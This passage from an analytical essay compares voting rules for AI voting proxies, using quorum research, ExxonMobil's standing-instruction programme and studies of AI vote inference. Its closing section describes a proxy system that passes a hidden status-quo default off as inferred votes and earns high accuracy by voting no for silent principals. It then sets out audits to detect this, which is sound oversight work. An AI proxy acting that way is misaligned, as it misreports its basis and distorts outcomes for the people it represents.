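The 40% rule was strict when turnout was low and had no effect once turnout passed 80%. In a ballot of 1,000 nurses, a vote of 390 in favour and 110 against would have failed, even though supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025 and repealed the 40% rule from 18 February 2026. It also provides for ending the 50% turnout requirement, but leaves the date to ministers. Non-voters in important public services therefore stopped counting against a strike under the 40% rule while they still counted against it under the turnout requirement.

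### Standing instructions at ExxonMobil

In September 2025, the oil company ExxonMobil launched a programme that lets individual ("retail") shareholders give it a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. The programme doesn't use AI, and a shareholder who joins may never look at a proposal again. Davis Polk, the law firm that helped design the programme, explains the reason for it in *New ExxonMobil program for retail shareholders aims to promote greater participation* (2025). Retail investors held nearly 40% of the company's shares, but only a quarter of those shares were voted at the previous annual meeting.

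ExxonMobil offers two versions of the instruction. One covers every vote, and the other excludes contested director elections and mergers that need shareholders' approval. Shareholders who sign up can leave at any time and get a yearly reminder that they are enrolled. They can also override the instruction at any meeting by voting as usual. Otherwise the company casts their votes around the day it publishes the proposals. In 2026 that was 8 April, seven weeks before the meeting.

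Bloomberg Law's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 shareholders with over 3% of the shares had joined ExxonMobil's voting program by 1 March 2026. The company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) puts the total at 150 million shares, or about 3.6%.

New York City's comptroller, acting for the city's police pension fund, proposed that ExxonMobil's programme also offer other standing instructions, such as voting against management or following an independent policy. The board opposed the proposal, which came to a vote on 27 May. According to ExxonMobil's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it received 709.7 million votes for and 2,304.5 million against, or 23.5% support excluding abstentions.

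If all 150 million enrolled shares voted against the proposal, they made up 5.0% of the votes counted. With those votes against it, a proposal the board opposes needs 52.6% of the other votes to pass, instead of 50%. This didn't change the result, because the proposal would have received only 24.8% without the enrolled shares. The actual effect was probably smaller, since some members would have voted with the board anyway and others may have overridden their instruction.

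More enrolment would matter much more. The table assumes that all the shares outside the programme vote, and that retail investors hold exactly 40%.

| Shares enrolled | Default share | Other votes needed for a change the board opposes | Other votes needed for a change the board supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 million, as in 2026 | 5% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| All retail shares that usually don't vote | 30% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
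| All retail shares | 40% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The 2026 results nearly match the middle row. If every share that cast no instructed vote had been added to the 150 million already on the board's side, the default share would have been 28% and the required support 70%. At full enrolment, investors outside the programme would have to oppose the board by more than five to one.

Unlike a status-quo default, standing instructions can help change when the board wants it, as the last column shows. The board usually opposes shareholders' proposals, but at the same meeting it asked shareholders to approve moving the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, and 71.2% agreed. Standing instructions added to that majority but were far too few to decide the result, since the lead was about 1.3 billion votes.

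The Texas vote also hints at which version members chose. It counted as a merger, so the narrower instruction didn't cover it, and about 13.9 million more shares went unvoted on it than on the other non-routine questions. If all those shares belonged to members with the narrower instruction, about 9% of the enrolled shares were under that instruction, and the rest were under the one that gave the board the vote on everything.

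Members also chose to join, which principals under a status-quo default may never have done. New York's comptroller had raised the idea of an option to abstain, and ExxonMobil replied that a shareholder can already abstain by not joining and not voting. The company is right that shareholders who ignore the programme aren't counted, whereas a principal whose proxy has a status-quo default is counted even if they do nothing.

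Joining is weaker evidence that a member agrees with any particular recommendation, because members sign up before they know what the proposals will be. The comptroller called the result "robo-voting". ExxonMobil rejected the label and compared the programme to an investor asking a fund manager to vote for them. It also argued that its board could not lawfully ask shareholders to vote against the board's own recommendations. The comptroller cited figures from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes, showing that retail investors supported environmental and social proposals more than institutions did in 2025. So retail investors who don't vote may not share the board's views, although those who enrol presumably lean towards them.

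An older practice at the same company comes even closer to the default. If a shareholder signs the ordinary voting form but leaves a question blank, the company votes as the board recommends on that question. Like an unspecified principal, the shareholder has given somebody authority to vote and has said nothing about the proposal, though the shareholder at least has the question in front of them.

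### Who gains from silence

A status-quo default changes campaigns' incentives. As in the earlier examples, an opponent's instruction doesn't alter the count. But each silent person who tells their proxy to vote for change narrows the gap by two votes, because a no vote becomes a yes vote. The next table shows how much the margin for change moves in each case when everybody has a proxy.

| What happens | Under abstention | Under a status-quo default |
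|---|---|---|
| A silent person declares support | up 1 | up 2 |
| A silent person declares opposition | down 1 | no effect |
| A supporter falls silent | down 1 | down 2 |
| An opponent falls silent | up 1 | no effect |
| An opponent becomes a supporter | up 2 | up 2 |

Supporters gain twice as much from each non-voter they win over, so they should campaign harder. Opponents gain two votes of margin for every supporter they discourage from voting, so they benefit more from confusing people, boring them or persuading them that the result is already certain than from arguing against the change.

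When only some people have proxies, opponents of a change can also add votes against it by signing up people who have no proxy and no interest in the vote, without persuading them of anything. A campaign against change, or a company that prefers things as they are, could do this on a large scale by giving proxies away.

The airline and railway elections offer some evidence that organisations respond to incentives like these. The old rule plainly rewarded employers for discouraging votes, and they could lawfully tell workers that the way to vote no was not to vote. The Communications Workers of America told the National Mediation Board that the rule also encouraged employers to pad the lists of eligible voters and intimidate workers. Delta disputed the research on this, calling one study biased and outdated, and the Board said some of the testimony had described lawful behaviour as interference.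 The Board didn't rely on employers' conduct when it changed the rule, and how common the abuses were remains uncertain.

The default may also reduce privacy. If opponents of change have no reason to instruct their proxies, most of the people who do will be supporters. An employer or a government with a list of who has given instructions could then identify likely supporters without seeing any votes. A proxy system could reduce this risk by keeping secret whether a principal has given any instruction.

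### What quorums do to turnout

Economists and political scientists have studied a related incentive for opponents to abstain in referendums with a participation quorum. The quorum makes the result valid only if enough people vote, whether for or against. Suppose 1,000 people can vote and at least 500 must do so. If 350 supporters and 250 opponents vote, the change passes. If the opponents all stay home, turnout falls to 35% and the change fails.

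*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models two rival groups that decide how much effort to put into getting their own side to vote. Herrera and Mattozzi found that a quorum can keep turnout below the required level even when turnout would have reached that level without a quorum. They call this a quorum paradox. In the example above, likewise, turnout is 60% without a quorum and 35% with a quorum of 50%.

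Their model also implies that a quorum must be less than half the turnout it is meant to produce, so a government that wants 50% of people to vote should require less than 25%. The intuition is that opponents gain nothing by staying away if supporters can reach the quorum without them. Nor does a quorum necessarily favour the status quo in the model, since both sides adjust their efforts. A similar adjustment could offset part of a status-quo default, if supporters respond to the double reward by bringing many more silent people into the vote. But change still fails if there are too few supporters, including silent ones, to outvote the opponents and the remaining defaults combined.

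In *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (2010), Luís Aguiar-Conraria and Pedro Magalhães studied referendums held since 1970 in European Union countries and found that a participation quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums may differ from the others in ways that also affect turnout, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but the effect is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

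That figure doesn't apply directly to AI proxies, because the incentives differ. Under a participation quorum, voting no can help a change pass. In a British strike ballot subject only to the 50% turnout rule, 480 yes votes from 1,000 members fail if nobody votes against. If 20 opponents vote, turnout reaches 50% and the strike goes ahead by 480 to 20. Under a status-quo default, a declared no vote has no effect on the result, so an opponent who enjoys stating an opinion loses nothing by doing so. The default might therefore discourage fewer opponents from voting than a quorum does.

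Under a quorum, opponents who stay silent take a risk. If enough other people vote, the change may pass because those opponents didn't vote against it. The default removes this risk by counting each silence as one no vote, whatever anybody else does. Opponents don't need to guess the turnout or agree on a boycott, and a busy person who mildly opposes a change could stay silent every time and never regret it.

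An approval quorum is somewhere in between. In Herrera and Mattozzi's model it is essentially equivalent to a participation quorum, but an opponent's vote can't help a change reach it, because only yes votes count towards the 40%. Votes against still matter if the yes side reaches the quorum. If 420 of 1,000 eligible voters vote yes, the change passes with 419 votes against and fails with 420. Once the quorum is more than half of the electorate, votes against no longer matter, just as under a status-quo default when everyone has a proxy.

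If opponents fall silent, expressed support becomes a poor guide to what people think. Suppose 450 of 1,000 principals support a change, 250 oppose it and 300 say nothing. Expressed support is 64%, but the change needs 71%, so it fails by 450 to 550. Now suppose 150 of the opponents stop instructing their proxies. Expressed support rises to 82% and the requirement rises to 91%, but nobody has changed their mind and the vote is the same. Someone who saw only the 82% would think the default had blocked an overwhelmingly popular change.

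## Choosing between the default, abstention and other rules

Suppose 1,000 principals each have a proxy. A proposed change has 390 declared supporters and 230 declared opponents, and the other 380 have said nothing. The table shows the outcome under seven rules. The last column gives the number of silent supporters who would have to speak up for the change to pass.

| Rule | Result | Extra supporters needed |
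|---|---|---|
| Abstention, simple majority | passes, 390–230 | none |
| 50% participation quorum | passes, with 620 expressed votes and a minimum of 500 | none |
| 60% of expressed votes | passes with 62.9% | none |
| 40% approval quorum | fails, ten yes votes short of 400 | 10 |
| Each silent principal counts as half a vote against | fails, 390–420 | 21 |
| Two thirds of expressed votes | fails with 62.9% | 71 |
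| Status-quo default | fails, 390–610 | 111 |

(The two quorum rules also require more yes votes than no votes.)

The change fails under both the two-thirds rule and the default. If 36 of the 230 opponents said nothing instead, it would pass under the two-thirds rule, because 390 is more than twice 194. Under the default, it would fail even if all 230 said nothing. The two-thirds rule makes change hard when many people object, while the default makes it hard when many people are silent, even if nobody objects. A group that wants broad agreement before it changes something is probably thinking of the two-thirds rule.

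By the earlier formula, counting each silence as half a vote against suits a group that considers an unwanted change three times as bad as an unwanted delay ($w = 3$). The lead of 160 disappears once each silence counts as 0.42 of a vote against, or $w$ of about 2.5, so the group would pass the change at $w = 2$ but reject it at $w = 3$.

### Asking some of the silent principals

None of these rules uses information about what the 380 silent principals want, but the group could ask some of them. Suppose it picks 200 at random, all of them answer, and 90 (45%) favour the change. If the other 180 have similar views, about 171 of the 380 favour it. Total support is then about 561 (390 plus 171), a clear majority of the 1,000.

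The 95% margin of error for the 45% figure is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200} \times \frac{380-200}{380-1}} \approx 0.048$$

The second fraction makes the margin smaller because the group has already asked more than half of the silent principals. A margin of 4.8 percentage points is about 18 people out of 380, so total support is probably between 543 and 579. A much smaller sample would also have been enough. If 27 of 60 (also 45%) had favoured the change, the estimate would have been 561 plus or minus 44.

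The sample only helps if the group uses it to estimate the views of the people it didn't ask. If the group just adds the answers to the count, there are 480 votes for and 340 against, with 180 principals still silent. The default counts those 180 as votes against, so the change fails by 480 to 520, although the best estimate of its support is 561.

Non-response is a bigger problem than the margin of error. Suppose only 120 of the 200 reply, and 54 of those (45% again) favour the change. If the other 80 all oppose it, support in the sample is 27% and total support is about 493, short of a majority. If they all favour it, total support is about 645. People who have never told their proxy anything may well ignore this request too, so following up with 60 people until nearly all of them answer is probably better than sending 200 people a single message.

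Whether a sample should settle a vote at all is also an open question. In its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, the Venice Commission (2022), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, says of a related case that officials must not use a sample to decide whether a popular initiative has enough valid signatures, because the invalid ones may be concentrated on a few sheets. They should keep checking until the number is beyond doubt.

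Picking individual principals at random avoids the problem with sheets, but the group could also meet the Commission's higher standard here. After the 200 answers, the change has 480 declared supporters and needs 21 more for a majority of everyone. If 45% of the remaining 180 favour it, the group would probably find those 21 after asking about 47 more people, and would no longer need an estimate.

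### Protecting a majority that is not paying attention

The best argument for counting silence against change is Vermeule's defence of absolute majorities as a protection against what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "intentional surprise". In this tactic, a minority waits until enough of its opponents are away and then passes something that the full body would reject. This doesn't work under an absolute majority rule, because absent members count against the measure. Vermeule compares the rule to an insurance policy because it lets members of the majority miss votes without losing control, in exchange for the extra work of assembling nearly everyone when they want to pass something themselves.

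Bentham didn't think the danger was great, since the majority could reverse the decision the next day. Vermeule replies that some decisions are hard to reverse in practice. A government may be unable to recover money it has paid out, and it can't make published information secret again. Repeal also takes time, and the minority may have wanted only to waste the majority's time. Irreversible decisions are a concern for a DAO, where a vote can send shared funds to someone who doesn't intend to return them.

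A supermajority rule is weaker protection against this tactic. In Vermeule's example, a legislature of 100 members is split 50–50, and 25 members from one side are away. The other side wins 50 to 25, which satisfies a rule requiring at least two thirds, although the full chamber would have tied. A higher quorum has a different weakness, because if two thirds of members must be present, 34 opponents can stop 66 supporters by walking out.

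The danger also applies to principals who don't know that a vote is happening, because people who never hear about a proposal are easier to surprise than legislators who chose to be absent.

But the premium is much higher. Legislators know the rule and usually know when a vote is coming, and party leaders can call them in. Vermeule even sees an advantage in requiring an absolute majority, because the majority knows exactly how many votes it needs. Supporters of the change in the example would need 111 more people, but they don't know which of the silent 380 agree with them, and those who agree don't know that their votes are needed.

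The default may also protect against something that isn't happening, since the tactic works only if absent principals lean against the measure. Principals who haven't heard about a vote may be as likely to favour the change as anyone else.

Vermeule's argument about accountability applies least well to AI voting proxies. An absolute majority rule lets a legislator help defeat a bad measure by staying away, without openly opposing a powerful supporter of it, because nobody can be sure why the legislator was absent. In 2004, for example, a resolution in the Philippine Senate to indict a controversial figure received nine votes for, none against and nine abstentions, and the Senate president ruled that it had failed. The nine who abstained may have been quietly opposing it. A principal who doesn't know about a vote can't be quietly opposing the measure.

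Ohio's experience suggests that the premium can be large even when people turn up to vote. Between 1851 and 1912, an amendment to the state constitution needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so voters who skipped the question counted against it. According to a legal history that Vermeule cites, most of the 34 amendments won a majority of the votes cast on the question, but only nine passed.

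Other ways of protecting people have fewer drawbacks. An AI proxy can tell its principal that a vote is coming, and the group can delay any proposal that few people have noticed. Committees of the US House of Representatives used proxies for a similar purpose until 1995, when absent members of the majority party could let somebody else vote for them. But Vermeule observes that a proxy vote given before a proposal exists is uninformed. The same is true of a status-quo default, because the designer chooses it before anyone has written the proposal.

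### A majority rule in name

Vermeule also argues that an absolute majority works partly like a supermajority rule but keeps the popular name "majority rule". The name seems to matter to people. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (2023) notes that "50% plus one" still dominates thinking about referendums, although countries use many thresholds.

Politicians have used this to their advantage. In 1975, reformers in the US Senate wanted to lower the requirement for ending a filibuster from two thirds to three fifths of the senators voting. Their opponents agreed to three fifths, but only if it meant three fifths of all senators. Counting all senators made filibusters harder to end than counting only those voting, and it attracted less attention than a higher fraction would have.

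Vermeule leaves open whether this kind of disguise is good. It might keep people committed to majority rule, or it might hide a requirement that they would otherwise reject. The second possibility seems worse for AI proxies. Anyone who reads "a majority of all members" can work out what it requires, but nobody could tell from "a majority of votes cast" that a setting in the proxy software has raised the requirement to 80.6% of expressed votes, as it does in the running example. If a group wouldn't openly adopt an 81% rule, it is hard to see why it should accept one that came from a default.

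### Does the existing policy deserve an advantage?

Dougherty and Edward (2010), in *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, compared the two rules using probability models of votes between two options in which some members are absent or abstain. They judged the results by five criteria, including the expected gain to society and how well the outcome responds to voters. Simple majority rule did better under most conditions on four of the five criteria when people voted sincerely, but the two rules performed much more similarly when people voted strategically.

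Vermeule objected that an earlier draft assumed everyone votes or abstains sincerely, and that it ignored the difficulty of organising a majority. The published comparison includes strategic voting, which answers the first objection. For principals who don't know about a vote, the sincere case is probably the better guide anyway, because they can't be staying silent for strategic reasons. The difficulty of organising a majority also counts against the default here, since silent principals are so hard to organise.

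A more basic objection is that giving either option an advantage requires justification. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) points out that under an ordinary supermajority rule, the existing policy wins whenever change falls short, even if nobody votes for the policy. It argues that defenders of such a rule must justify both the advantage and its size. In the example, the change falls 111 votes short of 501, but the existing policy, with only 230 declared supporters, falls 271 short.

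Goodin and List develop an alternative that holds both options to the same standard. If neither gets the required majority, the result is a tie, even if one option has more votes. They prove that no rule can combine all three of these properties:

- A minority can block a decision.
- The rule treats both options alike.
- A tie occurs only when the two sides have equal numbers of votes.

Simple majority rule treats the options alike and produces few ties, but it lets no minority block a decision. The status-quo default lets a minority block change and also produces few ties, but it favours one option. Goodin and List's rule treats the options alike but produces more ties.

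A proxy system could use those ties as a reason to ask more people for their views. If neither side had 501 declared supporters, the result would be "undecided", and the proxies would have to contact the silent 380. This would at least stop anyone from describing 230 votes as a majority for the existing policy. But some policy has to apply in the meantime. A town keeps its current speed limit until it decides on a new one, so the existing policy has a practical advantage until enough people answer.

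Official advice on referendums also goes against the default. The Venice Commission recommends against both participation and approval quorums, although it accepts an approval quorum or a special majority for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. Its example is a boycott like those described earlier, with 48% of electors in favour of a proposal, 5% opposed and 47% intending to abstain. Under a 50% participation quorum, the opponents can win by staying at home. If everyone had a proxy with a status-quo default, the proposal would fail by 48 to 52 whether or not the opponents voted.

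### When almost nobody has spoken

Abstention has a serious weakness of its own. If only 5% of a group of 1,000 principals have stated a view, 26 people can outvote 24 and decide the result for everyone, while the other 950 know nothing about it. A small group with a strong interest in the outcome, such as the people who would receive a payment, could easily supply 26 votes. Turnout averaged about 41% in the Swiss referendums covered by the earlier survey evidence, so abstention may be less reliable at 5% than that evidence suggests.

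A participation quorum prevents this, but an extra vote against a change can then cause it to pass, as in the British strike ballot example. With a minimum of 500 expressed votes, the change in the running example would fail with 390 votes for and 109 against, but pass if one more opponent voted no.

With proxies, the group also has to decide which votes count towards the quorum. If default or inferred votes count, participation is 100% whenever everyone has a proxy, so the quorum is always met, even if only 50 people have expressed a view. The quorum therefore has to count only expressed votes.

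Under an approval quorum, a no vote never helps a change, but some of the members who don't vote still count against it, so the quorum's level matters. A quorum of 25% would require at least 250 yes votes, which would stop the group of 26 but let the change with 390 supporters pass. The 40% quorum in the table blocks that change by ten votes, and the Scottish referendum of 1979 shows how much resentment such a result can cause.

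Illinois combines the two approaches for amendments to its constitution. According to Vermeule, an amendment needs either three fifths of the votes on the question or a majority of everyone who votes in the election, so strong support can make up for people who skip the question. A version for proxies would pass the change in the example, which has 62.9% of expressed votes. But it would also let a change pass when almost nobody has expressed a vote, since 30 of 50 expressed votes would be enough.

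### Predicting the missing votes

If AI could accurately predict how silent principals would vote, there would be little need to argue about what silence means, but a model can get most of the votes right and still get the total wrong. Suppose 171 of the 380 silent principals favour the change, and a model predicts 80% of the 380 votes correctly. If it is wrong about the same proportion of supporters and opponents, it predicts about 179 supporters, and the change passes with about 569 votes. If all 76 mistakes are supporters it predicts would vote against, it predicts only 95 supporters, and the change fails with 485.

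The change has 60 votes to spare, so the result would stand even if up to 60 of the 380 predictions were wrong in the same direction. The group could therefore rely on accuracy alone only if the model were right at least 84% of the time. If the model were less accurate, the group would also need to know whether its mistakes mostly overstate or understate support for the change.

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested this on 14 online consultations from the platforms Polis, Remesh and Make.org. Participants vote for or against short propositions written by other participants, and nobody has time to vote on all of them. The researchers gave several kinds of model 70% of the votes to learn from, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the remaining 15%. The methods ranged from simple comparisons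 between people with similar voting records to neural networks and, on three consultations, a small language model.

They then filled in all the missing votes and checked whether each proposition's approval rate fell within a range calculated from the votes people had actually cast. This range should contain the true approval rate 95% of the time. No method produced approval rates inside the range for more than 95% of propositions in any consultation. Accuracy on individual votes explained only about 5% of the variation in how often the approval rates fell within the range.

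The errors for particular groups were large. In three consultations with information about participants' age, gender and politics, the best method's largest group error on each proposition averaged 21.7 percentage points. Some of that is probably noise, because a small group may have few test votes on a given proposition, and picking the largest error tends to select the noisiest group. The approval test also assumes that people who voted on a proposition resemble those who didn't. If they differ, a method could predict the missing votes correctly and still give an estimate outside the range.

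However, longer profiles seem unlikely to solve the problem. With more votes from each person, the models predicted individual votes better, but the approval rates hardly improved. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that inference can supplement broad participation but can't replace it.

Mistakes that lean one way also appear when chatbots advise voters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a language model recommend parties to respondents in a German election survey, then compared its choices with those of a formula. The formula used experts' ratings of the parties to match people to parties on the issues they cared about. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters. Where they differed, the language model was much more likely to recommend the far-right AfD, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. The formula isn't necessarily right, but a difference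 this lopsided would not cancel out when votes are added up.

Some results for whole electorates look better. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) used people's social backgrounds to predict how they had voted in the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. For some of the OpenAI models, the average error in the parties' vote shares was in the same range as that of polls taken shortly before the election. This supports inferred votes less than it seems to, because the election result may have been in the models' training data, which is impossible for a vote that hasn't happened yet. The study measured this prior knowledge separately. People's backgrounds are also a better guide to the party they support than to their view on an obscure spending proposal.

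Models are also bad at recognising when a person would rather not vote. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that every model it tested predicted abstentions poorly. One likely reason is that the models learned about each proposal from speeches, only about 1% of which were neutral. Abstentions are also often tactical, and the simulation left those tactics out. A proxy with the same weakness would count people with no opinion as supporters or opponents.

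*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that a model's prediction can depend on which option the question lists first. It also points out that some people leave behind far more text and video than others, so AI would represent them better. It concludes that language models are not ready for full use in systems of this kind.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* describes an apparent remedy for inconsistent answers, which is to ask the model several times about each voter and take the most common answer. This can distort the total as rounding did in the shareholder design. If the model says yes 45% of the time for each of the 380 silent principals, a single answer for each produces about 171 yes votes, and the change passes. Taking the most common of 101 answers for each produces only about 59, and the change fails with a total of 449 yes votes.

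Inference is more promising for people who vote regularly and miss an occasional decision. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studied groups that make a series of decisions, each with several options. When some voters were absent, influence became less equal and some people went longer without getting anything they had approved. When each absent voter had an AI delegate that had learned from that person's past votes, fairness typically did not differ significantly from what full participation would have produced.

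But these delegates had a voting record to learn from, and a principal who has never said anything has none. The study also measured fairness over a long series of decisions, in which a mistake in one round can balance a mistake in another. That helps little with a one-time decision, such as whether to sell a park.

The voting method can also limit the damage. In *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, Pournaras (2025) reports that proportional methods withstand AI bias better than majority voting when AI represents people who would probably abstain. The evidence comes from the City Idea campaign, in which residents of the Swiss city of Aarau divided 50,000 francs among 33 possible projects. A proportional method can fund several projects that different groups like, so a biased prediction may affect only some of the money, whereas a few biased votes can reverse the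 whole result of a yes-or-no vote because only one side can win.

### What fund managers do for investors who never choose

Large fund managers already have to decide how to vote for millions of people who have given no instructions. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street now let some investors choose from a short menu of voting policies. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that every manager defaults to its own voting policy for investors who don't choose. The paper compares this with three other defaults: not voting, voting in the same proportions as other shareholders ("mirror voting"), and following the investors who did choose a policy.

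In the running example, mirror voting would give the change 62.9% of the silent votes, or 239, and it would pass by 629 to 371. Its share of the vote is the same as under abstention, but the change now appears to have the support of most of the 1,000 principals, although only 390 have said they want it. Mirror voting would therefore satisfy any quorum or absolute majority rule that counted these votes, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

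Brav and colleagues think it would be a bad default to follow the investors who opted in, because people who take the trouble to choose a policy probably have more extreme views than those who don't. Abstention could cause the same problem in a proxy system when very few principals have expressed a view, because those few would decide the result. Mirror voting is less risky for a fund because it copies the votes of all the other shareholders, who include pension funds and other large investors.

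They prefer to leave the votes with the manager, mainly because a manager with a large stake has a reason to study companies and some expertise in doing so. That argument doesn't support a status-quo default, since nobody studies the proposal before the proxy votes against it. Nor does it support giving the votes to the company that runs the proxies. In the example, that company would control 380 of the 1,000 votes and could pass the change 770 to 230 or defeat it 610 to 390.

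The choice of default matters because few people change it. Brav and colleagues cite the behavioural economist Richard Thaler and others, who found that people often stay with a default out of laziness, fear or distraction, so keeping it isn't evidence that they like it. Brav and colleagues think the manager's default works well only if investors can easily leave it.

They also estimated that sixteen close votes would have gone the other way if Vanguard's programme had covered all its index funds in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, two proposals by dissident shareholders would have failed without Vanguard's full support, while in 2025 the programme would mostly have helped challengers whom Vanguard opposed. Taking votes away from a default can thus help either side, depending on which side the default had favoured.

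A principal's general outlook can help a proxy infer votes, but the proxy can still get a particular vote wrong. In the programmes, investors who picked an environmental and social policy from the advisory firm Glass Lewis may have been surprised to learn that it often opposed companies' choice of auditor, in some years on most of the votes, because of a rule deep in the guidelines about auditors who had served for more than 20 years. Brav and colleagues also cite research on individual investors in which a general attitude towards management accounted for 56% of the variation in their votes, compared with 14% for the next most important factor.

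### Which rule suits which vote

For ordinary decisions that a later vote can reverse, abstention with a modest approval quorum seems the best starting point. The result follows the members who stated a preference, and the quorum prevents a tiny group from deciding for everyone. Any approval quorum up to 39% would let the change in the example pass. A group that usually hears from only a small share of its members needs a lower quorum, or the rule will have most of the disadvantages of the default.

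If a decision is hard to reverse or changes the group's basic rules, an open supermajority is better. Members can see what it requires, and the requirement stays the same whether 5% or 38% of principals are silent. A low approval quorum is still useful, because a supermajority alone doesn't stop a surprise vote by a small minority. A group could reasonably count part of the silence against change instead if it can agree on how much worse an unwanted change would be than a delay, but few groups will find that easy.

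A participation quorum is hard to recommend for a proxy system, because an approval quorum also guards against low participation without rewarding opponents for saying nothing.

Asking a sample makes most sense when the silent principals' views could plausibly change the result and most of the people asked will reply. In the example, a majority of all 1,000 principals favours the change if at least 111 of the 380 silent principals (about 29%) do. If the sample result is close to that figure, or many people don't reply, the group should ask the rest of the silent principals before it decides.

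Inferred votes are easiest to defend when principals have agreed to them, have a long record on similar questions, and can see and correct each vote before it counts. The group should also check the predictions against answers from a random sample of principals to see whether the errors favor one side. Without those conditions, a prediction is more useful as a suggestion to the principal.

The status-quo default suits only a narrow set of cases, in which principals know the rule, receive notice of each vote and can answer easily, and the group considers an unwanted change far worse than blocking a wanted one. Even then, its protection depends on how many people don't answer, so a group that wants a particular level of protection can get it more reliably by writing that level into its rules.

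## Testing a proxy system for a default nobody declared

A group that asks its proxies to infer votes may still end up with a status-quo default. A language model has to vote even for people it knows little about. If it usually votes for the existing policy in those cases, the result will be much the same as under a declared default, though the operator could truthfully call each of those votes an inference.

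Suppose 1,000 proxies vote on a change. Of the 700 principals who have stated a view, 420 support it and 280 oppose it. The proxies of the other 300 cast 50 votes for and 250 against, so the change fails by 470 to 530. Whether the group should trust this result depends on how many of those 250 votes were based on information about the principals.

High accuracy doesn't rule out a hidden default. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that fine-tuned models correctly predict people's choices between pairs of policies about 70% to 77% of the time, and *DAO-AI* (2025) scores a voting agent by how well it matches the votes of DAO members. A proxy system could do well on measures like these by copying the 700 stated votes and voting no for everyone else. If 180 of the 300 silent principals opposed the change, the system would cast 88% of the votes correctly, but the change would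 fail even with 540 of the 1,000 principals in favor.

### Labelling the votes and counting them again

The simplest check is to give every vote one of three labels:

- **Stated:** the record includes the principal's view on this question.
- **Inferred:** the record identifies something specific about the principal that the proxy used to predict the vote.
- **Default:** the record contains neither.

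The label should depend on what is in the record, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any vote. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys likewise want agents to distinguish between having a real basis for speaking for someone and guessing.

An auditor can test the "inferred" label by deleting the personal information and running the proxies again. If almost no votes change, the personal information had little effect on them. A single unchanged vote is weak evidence, because the principal may agree with the model.

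Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, made this comparison for personality tests. They gave four models people's social media posts, asked them to fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person would, and compared the answers with those the models gave without any posts. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and the models often gave near-average answers for people with unusually high or low scores. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, and voting on a policy is a different task. Still, the result is consistent with Habermolt's agents writing similar opinions from memory. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also suggests that AI copies of people differ too little from one another because personal information doesn't do enough to offset their shared underlying model.

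Suppose the labels show that 120 of the 300 votes in the example are based on real information, with 50 for and 70 against. The other 180 are defaults, all against. The group can count the vote in three ways.

| Votes included | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 470 | 530 | fails |
| Stated and inferred | 470 | 350 | passes |
| Stated only | 420 | 280 | passes |

If every vote is either stated or a default, the counts with and without defaults disagree exactly when:

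$$\tfrac{1}{2} < p \leq \frac{1}{2(1-u)}$$

The default doesn't affect the result when support is at or below one half, where the change fails anyway, or above the upper limit, where it passes anyway. Only votes with support between these limits need further inquiry. Under the bell curve used earlier, about 21% of votes fall in this range at a default share of 10%, and about 39% at 20%.

When the count includes inferred votes, the same test works if you replace $p$ with support among all non-default votes. In the example, that is 470 of 820, or 57.3%. The default share is 18%, so the upper limit is 61.0%, and the two counts give different results.

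A disagreement shows that the defaults decided the outcome, but not which outcome most principals wanted. The group could find that out by asking a sample of the silent principals.

Recounting also depends on the operator labelling votes honestly. If the operator had labelled all 300 votes "inferred", there would be no defaults to remove and the change would still fail. But the change would still pass if only stated votes were counted, and that difference is a good reason to test the proxies themselves.

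### Swapping which policy already exists

An auditor can test for a hidden lean by giving the proxies profiles that contain nothing relevant to the question and asking them to vote. The auditor then swaps which option is described as the existing policy, keeps everything else the same, and asks them to vote again. For example, the proxies could vote first on whether a town should raise its speed limit from 20 mph to 30, and then on whether it should lower the limit from 30 to 20.

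| Vote when the limit is 20 | Vote when the limit is 30 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | a lean towards the existing policy |
| 30 | 20 | a lean towards change |
| 20 | 20 | a preference for 20 |
| 30 | 30 | a preference for 30 |

The swap is necessary because a proxy might vote to keep a limit of 30 for a good reason, such as a prediction that most people prefer 30. That proxy would choose 30 in both versions, while one with a status-quo lean would change its vote when the description changed.

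The auditor needs many pairs of policies, because a model may give the same answer every time it sees the same empty profile. Suppose the proxy votes twice on each of 100 pairs, and the second version swaps which policy is described as existing and which as new. The proxy chooses the existing policy both times in 55 pairs, the new policy both times in 5, and the same policy regardless of its description in 40. Each of those 40 pairs contains one vote for the existing policy, so the proxy chose the existing policy in 150 of 200 votes, or 75%, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

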